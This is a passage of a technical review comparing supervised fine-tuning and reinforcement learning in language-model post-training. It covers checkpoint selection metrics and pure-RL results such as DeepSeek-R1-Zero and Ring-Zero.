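| SFT before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Clean GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight correct sums | 60.9% |
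| Eight wrong sums | 69.3% |

Wrong sums are unlikely to teach more than correct ones, so the difference between the last two rows is probably mostly chance. The advantage of form-only data over GSM8K solutions is more convincing. Nearly all the form-only datasets the researchers tried, which had 8 to 256 examples, led to better results than any of the 361 GSM8K datasets. The best set of correct sums reached 69.8%.

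Imitating thousands of full solutions thus seems to have harmed the model in a way that RL didn't undo, even when the solutions were correct. The paper suggests that detailed, problem-specific strategies and more training together restricted what the model explored during RL. It didn't test the two separately, so the harm could come from the content of the solutions, the amount of SFT, or both.

The model trained without SFT scored low partly because the grader accepted an answer only if it followed an exact marker. With 32 attempts per problem, this model solved 80.1% of the problems, and the other models' leads over it shrank to less than ten points. The model could solve most of the problems, but it did not reliably do so in the form the grader required.

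Across the 361 datasets, accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with accuracy after RL. This doesn't rule out an effect of SFT quality, because the scores after RL were so close together that there was little variation to predict. The experiment also covers only one small model and school mathematics, where the reward can identify a correct answer with certainty.

### Why a higher SFT loss doesn't show harm

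Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that RL after SFT raises the SFT loss. This result is much weaker than a proof that RL must undo SFT.

The proof assumes that the SFT model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ matches its training data exactly. It then uses the ideal RL policy given earlier, with the SFT model as the reference:

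$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the SFT model's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides and averaging over the training data gives the change in the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_{\text{RL}}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_{\text{SFT}}) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[r(x,y)\right]\right] \ge 0$$

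The change can't be negative because, by Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least as large as the exponential of the average. The change also equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{RL}})$, averaged over the inputs. So the theorem means that if a model already fits the data perfectly, any further training that changes its outputs, good or bad, will make it fit the data less well.

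Suppose that in the SFT data, 50% of the answers to a problem use one correct method, 30% use another correct method, and 20% are wrong. An SFT model that matches the data is right 80% of the time. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and $\beta = 1$, ideal RL raises this to 92%, but it also raises the SFT loss by 0.065 because the model produces fewer of the data's mistakes. If every answer in the data were correct, they would all earn the same reward, and RL would change neither the model nor the loss.

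Real SFT models don't match their data exactly, so Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for two epochs to judge whether sentences were grammatical, then applied GRPO. The SFT loss on test examples jumped as soon as RL began and eventually exceeded the untuned model's.

A higher loss doesn't show that the model got worse at the task, because loss depends heavily on confidence. A model that is 80% sure of every answer and right 80% of the time has a loss of 0.50. A model that is 99.9% sure and right 85% of the time has a loss of 1.04, although it makes fewer mistakes. RL tends to make models more confident, so it can raise both accuracy and loss.

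Niu and colleagues have better evidence of harm for the opposite order, RL followed by SFT, because they measured accuracy there. The model ended at about 67%, slightly below the untuned model's 69%.

### Whether undoing comes first

Researchers in robotics and games have measured a distinct early phase of unlearning in offline-to-online RL, where an agent first learns from recorded data and then practises for itself. Its performance sometimes drops sharply when practice begins. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) traced this drop to the agent's value estimates, its predictions of how much reward each action will bring.

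Some offline methods deliberately keep reward estimates low for actions that the data doesn't cover, so that the agent won't rely on untested actions. But the estimates can end up far below the real rewards. Suppose the agent's best action earns 0.8 but has an estimate of 0.2. If the agent tries a worse action and earns 0.4, that action now looks better. The agent switches to it and performs worse until further experience corrects the estimate for the best action. Cal-QL prevents this by keeping the estimates from falling below the value of a reference policy, such as the one that produced the data.

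Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied a related drop in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. It occurs when the agent stops training on the old data and its value estimates fail in new situations. They largely avoided it by first collecting a small amount of experience with the pretrained policy.

This mechanism doesn't apply to most SFT-then-RL training. SFT produces no value estimates and GRPO doesn't use any, so there are none to correct. PPO does train a network to estimate values, and a badly calibrated one could cause an early drop.

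In language models, the evidence on timing suggests a gradual process. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) ran RL for up to 16 epochs on models already trained with SFT on DNA, RNA or protein tasks. Scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks generally rose together. The largest gains were on the unfamiliar tasks, and most of those gains came in the first few epochs. A rapid reversal of SFT's damage could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary learning, because RL often makes most of its progress early, as in Cui and colleagues' runs.

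When RL restores abilities lost during SFT in these language-model experiments, it seems to do so gradually, as a by-product of learning to earn reward. None of the experiments shows a separate first phase in which RL must undo SFT before it can improve the model. Recovery is also selective. Rewards for correct mathematics can replace faulty reasoning but may not improve instruction following. After very long SFT, RL can fail to restore the lost abilities and may even weaken them further.

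## Why the best SFT checkpoint may be a poor start for RL

Developers save many checkpoints during SFT but usually run RL from only one, because an RL run can take days. The obvious choice is the checkpoint with the highest score. In large companies, separate teams often handle SFT and RL, so the SFT team has a strong incentive to hand over its highest-scoring checkpoint.

The best SFT checkpoint is usually chosen by pass@1, but RL learns from problems that the model solves in some attempts and fails in others. Suppose checkpoint A always solves 40 of 100 problems and never solves the other 60, while checkpoint B solves 80 of them in 35% of its attempts and never solves the other 20. A has the higher pass@1, at 40% against 28%, but RL has no successes to reinforce on the 60 problems A fails, while B provides both successes and failures on 80 problems. If RL made every occasional success reliable,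 A would stay at 40% and B would reach 80%.

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) ran RL on models that had learned to navigate app screens through one to five epochs of SFT. The one-epoch model earned less reward at first, but it learned faster and finished with the highest reward. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger SFT checkpoints can also perform worse after RL than weaker ones on reasoning tasks. The paper attributes this to the difference between the expert text used in SFT and the text the model generates for itself during RL.

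A low score after SFT can even be planned for. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) used SFT to teach a four-billion-parameter model to reason in a new way, through code. The model's average score fell from 62.9% to 48.1%, and RL then raised it by 29.9 points.

### Hundreds of models before and after RL

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters to test how well SFT scores predict the result of RL. They started from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base. They fine-tuned these models on mathematical reasoning by stronger models, then ran RL using GRPO with 16 answers per problem and no KL penalty. They ran RL at least four times for each SFT recipe, reported the best result, and averaged scores over seven mathematics benchmarks.

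In one set of Llama runs, the SFT score explained 43% of the variation in the final score, a correlation of about 0.66. Models that scored higher after SFT tended to finish higher, but with many exceptions. In the experiments with corrupted solutions, the correlation almost vanished.

Whether models with higher SFT scores also scored higher after RL depended on how they were trained. When Kang and colleagues gave Mistral more examples, its scores before and after RL both rose. When they repeated the same examples, its SFT score kept rising for four epochs, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. Training for eight epochs instead of two raised the score before RL but visibly lowered the score after it. In another comparison, on MATH-500, Llama models trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5% lower before RL than models trained on repeated ones, but 5.94% higher after it.

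A little repetition still helped. For the same amount of SFT, two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL, apparently because one pass left the models undertrained.

Short examples had a similar effect to heavy repetition. Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores faster than training on a random selection, but led to significantly lower scores after RL. Kang and colleagues point out that short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so the model learns them easily but gains less from them. Examples that stay close to the base model should cause less forgetting, but they may not contain the reasoning that RL would build on.

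The problem was clearest with Qwen3. Every SFT dataset raised its score substantially before RL, but its score after RL fell with more epochs of SFT, and RL straight from the base model often gave a better result. Even for Qwen3, though, whether SFT helped depended on the choice of examples. Its best final scores came from SFT on the longest examples, or on 10,000 of the longest and 10,000 of the shortest.

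### Two better predictors

Kang and colleagues found two measurements that predicted the final score better than pass@1. One is held-out loss, the SFT loss on examples kept out of training. With more epochs, held-out loss rose, eventually sharply, even while pass@1 was still improving. RL added less when this loss was higher. Loss and accuracy can rise together because loss also penalises overconfidence.

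The other predictor is pass@k with a large k, in this case 64. If a model gets a problem right in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Kang and colleagues made 256 attempts at each problem. A problem solved in four of those attempts has a pass@1 score of only 1.6% but a pass@64 score of 69%. For a problem solved in 128 attempts, the scores are 50% and almost 100%. Pass@64 therefore gives much more weight than pass@1 to rare successes, which RL can turn into frequent ones.

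The researchers tested the predictors by fitting a straight line to half of the SFT models and using it to predict the final scores of the rest. They repeated this with 100 random splits. The table shows the share of variation that each measurement explained.

| Model, and what differed between SFT runs | SFT models | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, amount of data and epochs | 16 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
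| Mistral, amount of data and epochs | 10 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Llama, choice of examples | 17 | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| Mistral, choice of examples | 12 | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

The last two rows have no figures for held-out loss because it isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different kinds of examples. A model trained on short solutions may have a high loss on long ones simply because they look different from its training examples.

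Pass@64 also ranked the models well, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.98, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for pass@1. But each row is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models. The second row is especially uncertain, with standard errors of 0.26 for held-out loss and 0.32 for pass@64. Kang and colleagues also left Qwen3 out of these tests because its final scores were mostly close together. The table therefore doesn't show whether a developer could have told from pass@64 to skip SFT for Qwen3.

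*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found similar results for robot control. Among checkpoints with similar pass@1, those with higher pass@k at large k did better after further training. But on some tasks, a much earlier checkpoint with lower pass@1 but even higher pass@k overtook them if RL ran for long enough. The best starting point can therefore depend on how much RL a developer can run.

### Stopping when variety peaks

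Held-out loss may show too late that SFT has gone too far. In *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model can drift too far from its base before ordinary overfitting begins, which they call "distributional forgetting". The card-game experiments showed a similar early decline.

Li and colleagues recommend stopping SFT when the variety of the model's answers peaks. On mathematics benchmarks, the checkpoints with the most varied answers led to better results after RL than those that scored highest before it. Li and colleagues measure variety by entropy and self-BLEU, which compares a model's samples by counting the short word sequences they share. A high self-BLEU score means that the samples are similar, but a low score can reflect different wording rather than different methods.

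*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* tested entropy as a predictor on programming problems. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for one to six epochs and ran the same GRPO training from five checkpoints. They measured entropy only at the first token of the answer. The table shows averages over three repetitions.

| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL |
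|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The SFT checkpoint with the highest pass@1 gave the worst RL result. Pass@64 would have been little help in choosing a checkpoint, because it ranged only from 89.7% to 93.2% before RL. The highest pass@10 during RL correlated at +0.69 with entropy and −0.75 with pass@1.

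The size of the effect is doubtful, though, because the last two columns are inconsistent. They come from separate evaluations, with 20 and 128 samples per problem, and the longest-trained model's score after RL is higher than its supposed peak during RL. That model is last in both columns, but it trails the one-epoch model by 32.5 points in one and 4.4 in the other. In the 128-sample evaluation, RL also lowered pass@10 for all five checkpoints.

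In a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, RL did not reverse the order of the checkpoints, which finished within about four points of each other. The researchers attribute the difference to the success rate. If a model solves fewer than 8.3% of problems per attempt, more than half of its groups of eight attempts have equal rewards and so give no signal. DeepSeek-Coder started far above this level, at 35% to 41%. In one run, the longest-trained Qwen model fell to 2% during RL, a rate at which about 85% of groups would give no signal. This can explain why the model didn't recover fully, but not why its success rate fell.

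Another result from the same experiments shows that entropy alone is not enough. The researchers repeated the longest SFT run with label smoothing, which takes a tenth of the target probability from the expert's token and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary. This raised pass@1 to 60.0% before RL, yet pass@10 never exceeded 21.4% during RL. A lack of signal would have left the model roughly unchanged, so something else must have made it worse. Label smoothing adds entropy, but most of the extra probability goes to tokens that make no sense in context, so it doesn't give RL useful alternatives.

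### Too little SFT is also a risk

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), RL worked much better once SFT had run for about 2,000 steps. The model's accuracy before RL had improved only moderately by then, so pass@1 would not have shown how much better RL would work. Continuing SFT up to step 4,000 did not reduce the model's ability to learn from RL. Stopping SFT as soon as entropy starts to fall could therefore leave a model without skills it needs.

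*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) found that RL can fail after either too little or too much SFT. It trained a 30-billion-parameter model to use tools, then ran RL from the checkpoints after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. Training eventually collapsed from the 1-epoch and 16-epoch checkpoints, even though the 16-epoch checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the 8-epoch one.

The paper connects the later failure partly to a numerical problem. RL systems often use one program to generate answers and another to compute the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. This mismatch was about five times larger for the 16-epoch model than for the 8-epoch one.

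The 30% share that worked best in *SPEAR* (2,250 of the 7,500 MATH training problems) also suggests using a moderate amount of SFT. Even a smaller share was better than none.

This experiment doesn't establish 30% as a general rule. A larger SFT share left fewer problems for RL. The reward was also unusual because it gave partial credit for following the teacher's sequence of mathematical expressions. RL therefore supplied some of the teacher's guidance that normally comes from SFT, which may have reduced the amount of SFT the model needed.

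### What Meta changed for Llama 4

Some developers have cut back SFT for these reasons. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported that SFT and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, "can over-constrain the model". Meta found that this could restrict exploration during RL and lower accuracy, particularly in reasoning, programming and mathematics.

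For Llama 4 Maverick, Meta used older Llama models to rate the difficulty of its training data and removed more than half of it as too easy. It ran a light SFT stage on the rest, then RL on harder problems, and finished with a light DPO stage. During RL, it alternated between training the model and using it to filter out problems that had become easy. For the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta removed 95% of the SFT data and discarded RL problems for which all the answers earned the same reward.

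These changes fit Kang and colleagues' finding that easy examples can raise SFT scores without preparing a model well for RL. Meta's account is good evidence that a large developer saw the problem in practice, although the two sources aren't fully independent, since most of Kang's team worked at Meta. Meta also changed the amount of SFT, the difficulty of the data and the RL method together, and published no figures that separate their effects, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reducing SFT.

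### Choosing a checkpoint

Kang and colleagues recommend using held-out loss to remove weak candidates and pass@k to rank the rest. Combined with the other findings, this suggests the following procedure:

1. Save checkpoints throughout SFT, and keep the base model as a candidate.
2. Sample answers to the RL training problems, using the group size and temperature planned for RL. Drop any checkpoint for which very few groups contain both successes and failures.
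3. Among checkpoints trained on the same data, drop any that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another.
4. Rank the remaining checkpoints by pass@64 on problems that are not in the final test. If two are close, prefer the one with higher entropy and lower self-BLEU.
5. Run a short period of RL from the best two or three, and continue with the most promising.

Reading some of a checkpoint's answers can reveal problems that metrics such as loss don't show. *HaPRL* (2026) trained a model to search for details in images and found that checkpoints with lower loss often cropped the same part of an image repeatedly or got stuck in loops. It chose its starting checkpoint for RL by checking answers to 20 held-out prompts.

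Short RL runs can also be misleading, because the model that improves fastest at first may not end with the highest score. Based on the programming experiments, the researchers suggest stopping a run if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150, which would make a 400-step run 62.5% shorter. But they set this limit using the same checkpoints they tested it on. Their limit for entropy before RL, 0.18, would have flagged the 1.9-epoch Qwen checkpoint, which had the best pass@10 after RL. Entropy is safer for comparing checkpoints of one model than as a fixed cut-off.

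Measuring pass@64 takes a lot of computation. A developer who samples 256 attempts at each of 500 problems has to generate 128,000 answers per checkpoint. That may be worthwhile before an RL run that occupies eight processors for five days, as some of Kang and colleagues' runs did, but it is harder to justify when each attempt is a long task with many tool calls.

None of these measurements shows whether practice on one problem will help with others. *Behavior Injection* (Cen, Yao et al., 2025) identifies this transfer as a condition for successful RL, separate from having a success rate that gives useful feedback. So two checkpoints with the same pass@64 and entropy could still learn at different rates.

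Kang and colleagues tested their predictors only on mathematics and GRPO, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. The programming experiments add only two models, and pass@64 barely differed between the checkpoints of one of them. It is uncertain how well the predictors work for much larger models, other RL algorithms, or tasks such as writing, where the reward is a matter of judgement.

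## Pure RL and SFT-then-RL compared on reasoning tasks

A developer can also skip SFT and run RL directly on the base model. The best-known precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind announced in October 2017. It learned only by playing against itself, whereas the earlier AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, had learned partly from human games. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee, winning 100 games to 0, and after 40 days it had overtaken every earlier version.

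Go suits pure RL unusually well. When a program plays against itself, every game has a winner and a loser, so even a beginner has both wins and losses to learn from. A language model practising on a hard mathematics problem may fail every attempt. DeepMind also redesigned the network and the search between AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, so dropping the human games may not explain all of the improvement.

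### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained two reasoning models from the same 671-billion-parameter base, DeepSeek-V3-Base. One, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had no SFT. They suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored, partly because people's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts behind them.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO on mathematics, programming, science and logic. In each training step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It received one reward for a correct result and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags, but nothing graded the reasoning. The KL penalty was weak, with $\beta = 0.001$, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty was no longer measured against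 the base model.

Over 10,400 steps of RL, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Combining several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. But its base model had probably already been trained on similar reasoning, because the pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, along with some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. Pure RL skips SFT but still starts from a model that learned by imitating text.

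The second model, DeepSeek-R1, went through four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand examples, the cold start.
2. RL on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for reasoning in one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems.
4. RL on reasoning problems and general requests, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The cold-start examples came largely from R1-Zero. The researchers sampled several of its solutions to each problem and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

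| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after cold start | R1 after first RL | R1 after second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
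| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero and R1 were trained separately from the same base model, so the 19-point AIME gap between R1-Zero and the cold-start model does not mean that the cold start lowered the score. Fine-tuning on a few thousand cold-start examples raised the base model's score from about 16% to 59%, most of the way to R1-Zero's.

The closest comparison between pure RL and SFT-then-RL is between R1-Zero and R1 after its first RL stage. R1-Zero was ahead in mathematics and science, but well behind in programming and following instructions. It led by about one problem out of 30 on AIME and by 14 points on CNMO, where the final R1 still scored lower.

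The two models also differed in ways unrelated to SFT. Late in training, the researchers doubled R1-Zero's maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and its score jumped. R1's first RL stage kept the shorter limit and included a reward for using one language, which slightly lowered performance. The comparison therefore can't show that the cold start held R1 back. It also doesn't test the suspicion about human reasoning, because R1 learned from rewritten versions of R1-Zero's solutions.

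### Pure RL at a trillion parameters

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, ran pure RL on Ling-2.5-1T-Base, a trillion-parameter base model, raising its score on the 2026 AIME problems to 84.2%. By then its answers had become very long, and the mismatch between the program that generated answers and the one that computed updates put training at risk of collapse.

The researchers dealt with both issues by adding an SFT stage. They sampled several solutions to each problem from the RL-trained model, kept the shortest correct one, and had the model cut parts it judged redundant. They then fine-tuned the original base model on these solutions for three epochs and resumed RL, this time without a KL penalty.

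| Stage | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL from the base model | 84.2 | 66.2 | 59.3 |
| Base model after SFT on the shortened solutions | 88.1 | 71.2 | 63.8 |
| Further RL | 92.5 | 78.1 | 72.7 |

HMMT is an American student competition, and IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad-style problems. The finished model, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, is called "Zero" because it was trained without human-written solutions, but its later training stages are SFT-then-RL. RL could still improve the model a lot after SFT on its own shortened solutions. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs causes no more forgetting than RL does. Tang and colleagues don't report a run that continued RL for equally long without SFT, so we can't tell how much SFT contributed to the final score.

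Pure RL was less effective on a smaller model. A 104-billion-parameter version of Ling reached about 72% on AIME 2024 after 5,200 steps of pure RL, while the larger model reached 89% in 3,600. The smaller model reached 86% with SFT on solutions from an RL-trained expert, apparently the larger model. Tang and colleagues conclude that imitation is more efficient when a good teacher exists, but that the strongest models can surpass their teachers only through further exploration.

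### Reasoning that people can follow

Readability matters as well as accuracy when choosing a recipe, because people who oversee a model may want to read its reasoning to find where it made a mistake or to see whether it guessed. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and DeepSeek added the cold start mainly to fix this. Guo and colleagues call the motivation "primarily product-driven", since users find reasoning in a natural first-person voice more intuitive.

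The cold start alone didn't keep the reasoning readable. R1 still mixed languages during RL, so the researchers rewarded it for the share of words in the intended language. When they collected R1's solutions for the second SFT stage, they still had to discard some with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. The language reward slightly reduced performance, and it measured only one part of readability, since reasoning entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

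Guo and colleagues warn that a humanlike reasoning style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. They add that the vivid style reflects DeepSeek's design choices, not humanlike intelligence. The cold-start examples had gone through several rewrites, so R1 learned to present its reasoning in a style people had chosen. This makes the text easier to check for errors, but it isn't evidence that the text describes how the model reached its answer.

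*Ring-Zero* offers newer evidence that RL can produce orderly reasoning without human examples. The trillion-parameter model began to divide its solutions into numbered steps without being rewarded for it. The 104-billion-parameter model needed a specially designed reward to do the same. Tang and colleagues also had a language model compare Ring's reasoning with that of four other strong models on 90 AIME problems. It rated Ring's reasoning clearer than each other model's in most cases. On the problems that all five models solved, Ring used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as any of the others.

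No people took part in the comparison, so it is weak evidence about human readers. A language model may rate short text with headings higher even when the argument is no easier to follow. The SFT stage had also trained Ring on shortened solutions, so pure RL alone can't explain Ring's clarity. Tang and colleagues list poor readability among the faults of a simple pure-RL run.

One of Ring's solutions shows why readability matters for oversight. The model decided that a vector problem was badly worded, worked out what its author had probably intended, and wrote that it would "wing it" and answer 2. A person reading this can see that the answer is a guess, but a reward based on the final answer would be the same as for a proper derivation.

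### A small model trained from scratch

The comparisons so far involve huge models whose recipes differ in several ways at once. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, set up a more controlled test. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained copies of each checkpoint in several ways:

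- GRPO alone, with 32 answers per problem, which they call direct RL.
- SFT on one worked solution per problem.
- SFT on every available solution, about 23 per problem.
- Each kind of SFT followed by GRPO on the same problems.

All the problems came from OpenMathInstruct, which has several solutions to most problems. The researchers trained until scores stopped improving, so they compared the best result of each method rather than its speed.

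Direct RL worked surprisingly early in pretraining on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Starting from a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, it beat SFT on pass@1 and matched SFT-then-RL, and its pass@8 and pass@32 were about the same as those of both methods. After pretraining, the model therefore did as well without any worked solutions as a model trained to imitate one for every problem.

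The earliest results, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, are less reliable because some runs failed depending on the random seed, and Bansal and colleagues report the successful ones. In one failed run, the reward on the training problems rose almost exactly as it did in a successful run, so a developer could not have detected the failure from that reward. On held-out problems, the failed run earned little more than the small reward for correct formatting.

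Skipping SFT also saved little computing time, because SFT took a few hours and RL took several days. Direct RL does remove the need to obtain worked solutions.

### Whether RL widens or narrows after SFT

In *RL Excursions*, RL after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to the same pretraining checkpoint raised both. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RL narrows a model only when SFT comes first, and that SFT is what limits exploration.

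By the end of training, the two recipes had reached about the same pass@32, so neither model could solve clearly more problems than the other in 32 attempts. SFT raised pass@32 a great deal, and the RL that followed lowered it slightly. Direct RL started from the untuned model's lower score and raised it to about the same level. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so RL had fewer new solutions to find.

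A rise in pass@32 also doesn't prove that a model has learned something new. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a pass@32 of about 6%. If RL raises its success rate to once in 20 attempts, pass@32 rises to about 81%, even though the model could already find the solution.

Tang and colleagues found that during pure RL, pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. RL can therefore stop widening the range of problems a model can solve even without an earlier SFT stage. Matsutani and colleagues found that RL applied directly to a 7B base model reduced the number of distinct correct routes. SFT may make narrowing start sooner, but it isn't the only cause.

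SFT did more lasting damage to other skills. On six tests outside mathematics, it lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, whether the model trained on one solution per problem or on all of them. Direct RL left these scores almost unchanged. But SFT used a learning rate forty times higher than RL's, and RL had a KL penalty to limit how far the model drifted. As in Rajani and colleagues' comparison, the gap's size may depend partly on these settings.

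### When worked solutions still helped

Direct RL did worse on MATH, which has harder problems. It improved every pretraining checkpoint but always scored lower than SFT-then-RL. To close the gap, Bansal and colleagues tried a larger model, with four billion parameters. It scored higher overall, but RL raised its score no more than it had raised the smaller model's. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining data helped much more. Direct RL then matched SFT on MATH and came closer to SFT-then-RL.

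The extra text included about 900 million tokens of conversational solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model still learned from worked solutions, but earlier and mixed with other text. This suggests that a developer may be able to skip a separate SFT stage by putting its content into pretraining, but it doesn't show that the content is unnecessary.

When trained on all 23 or so solutions per problem, SFT alone beat both direct RL and SFT-then-RL on GSM8K at pass@8 and pass@32. Adding RL after this SFT gave the best pass@1. This agrees with the earlier finding that SFT preserves variety better when the examples show different ways to solve the same problem. However, few developers have 23 good solutions to every problem unless a stronger model can write them.

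Bansal and colleagues then tried to get the benefits of both methods by using them at the same time. In each step, one optimiser computes an update $\Delta_{\text{RL}}$ from the model's own answers, and another computes $\Delta_{\text{SFT}}$ from worked solutions. Both start from the same weights $\theta$, and the model moves by their average:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{RL}} + \Delta_{\text{SFT}}\right)$$

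Each optimiser keeps its own running record of gradient sizes, so large gradients from one objective don't distort the step sizes of the other. Among the recipes that used one solution per problem, this method had the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint, and it preserved general skills about as well as direct RL. But its pass@1 was lower than with direct RL or SFT, so it is better suited to developers who can sample and check many answers than to those who need the first answer to be right.

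### What "base model" and "RL" mean in other comparisons

Results from one family of models may not carry over to another. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tested pure RL on ten base models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their behaviour developed in clearly different ways during training. Most earlier attempts to reproduce R1-Zero had used Qwen2.5, whose base models were already good at following instructions and reflecting on their answers. Pure RL can look easier than it is when the base model already has the habits that SFT would teach. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, though, small models from other families also began to reconsider their answers during RL.

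Chen, Tu and colleagues studied models that read both images and text and had already had instruction training. The harm they found is therefore good evidence against adding a second imitation stage, but weaker evidence about whether a base model needs a first one.

Researchers often cite a third paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), which introduced the card game described earlier, as evidence that RL works better than SFT. Qu (2026) writes in *Primitives and Paths* that SFT helped to establish the output format and initial behaviour in these experiments, while RL generalised more strongly in controlled tasks. Chu, Zhai and colleagues started their RL runs from models that had already been through SFT, so they compared more SFT with RL after SFT and didn't test pure RL. The later card-game experiments also weaken both claims in the paper's title, since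 RL didn't beat the best SFT checkpoint, and Lin, Sang and colleagues got SFT to generalise by varying the card values.

The choice of demonstrations matters as much in the other comparisons. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* argues that a comparison of SFT and RL is ill-defined unless it specifies where the demonstrations come from. "SFT" is a different treatment in each of these comparisons, because R1's demonstrations came from a related model trained with RL, Ring's came from an earlier version of Ring, and those in *RL Excursions* came from an existing dataset.

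### Pure RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds

Many of these results depend on coverage, meaning the probability that the starting model gives to good answers. The ideal RL policy given earlier shows why coverage matters less in theory than in practice. As *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* points out, it implies that the relative probability of two answers $a$ and $b$ after RL is

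$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

If a correct answer $a$ is a million times less likely than a wrong answer $b$, the first term on the right is −13.8. With a reward difference of 1 and R1-Zero's $\beta$ of 0.001, the second term is +1,000. The correct answer should therefore become far more likely than the wrong one, and if it doesn't, the KL penalty is not the reason.

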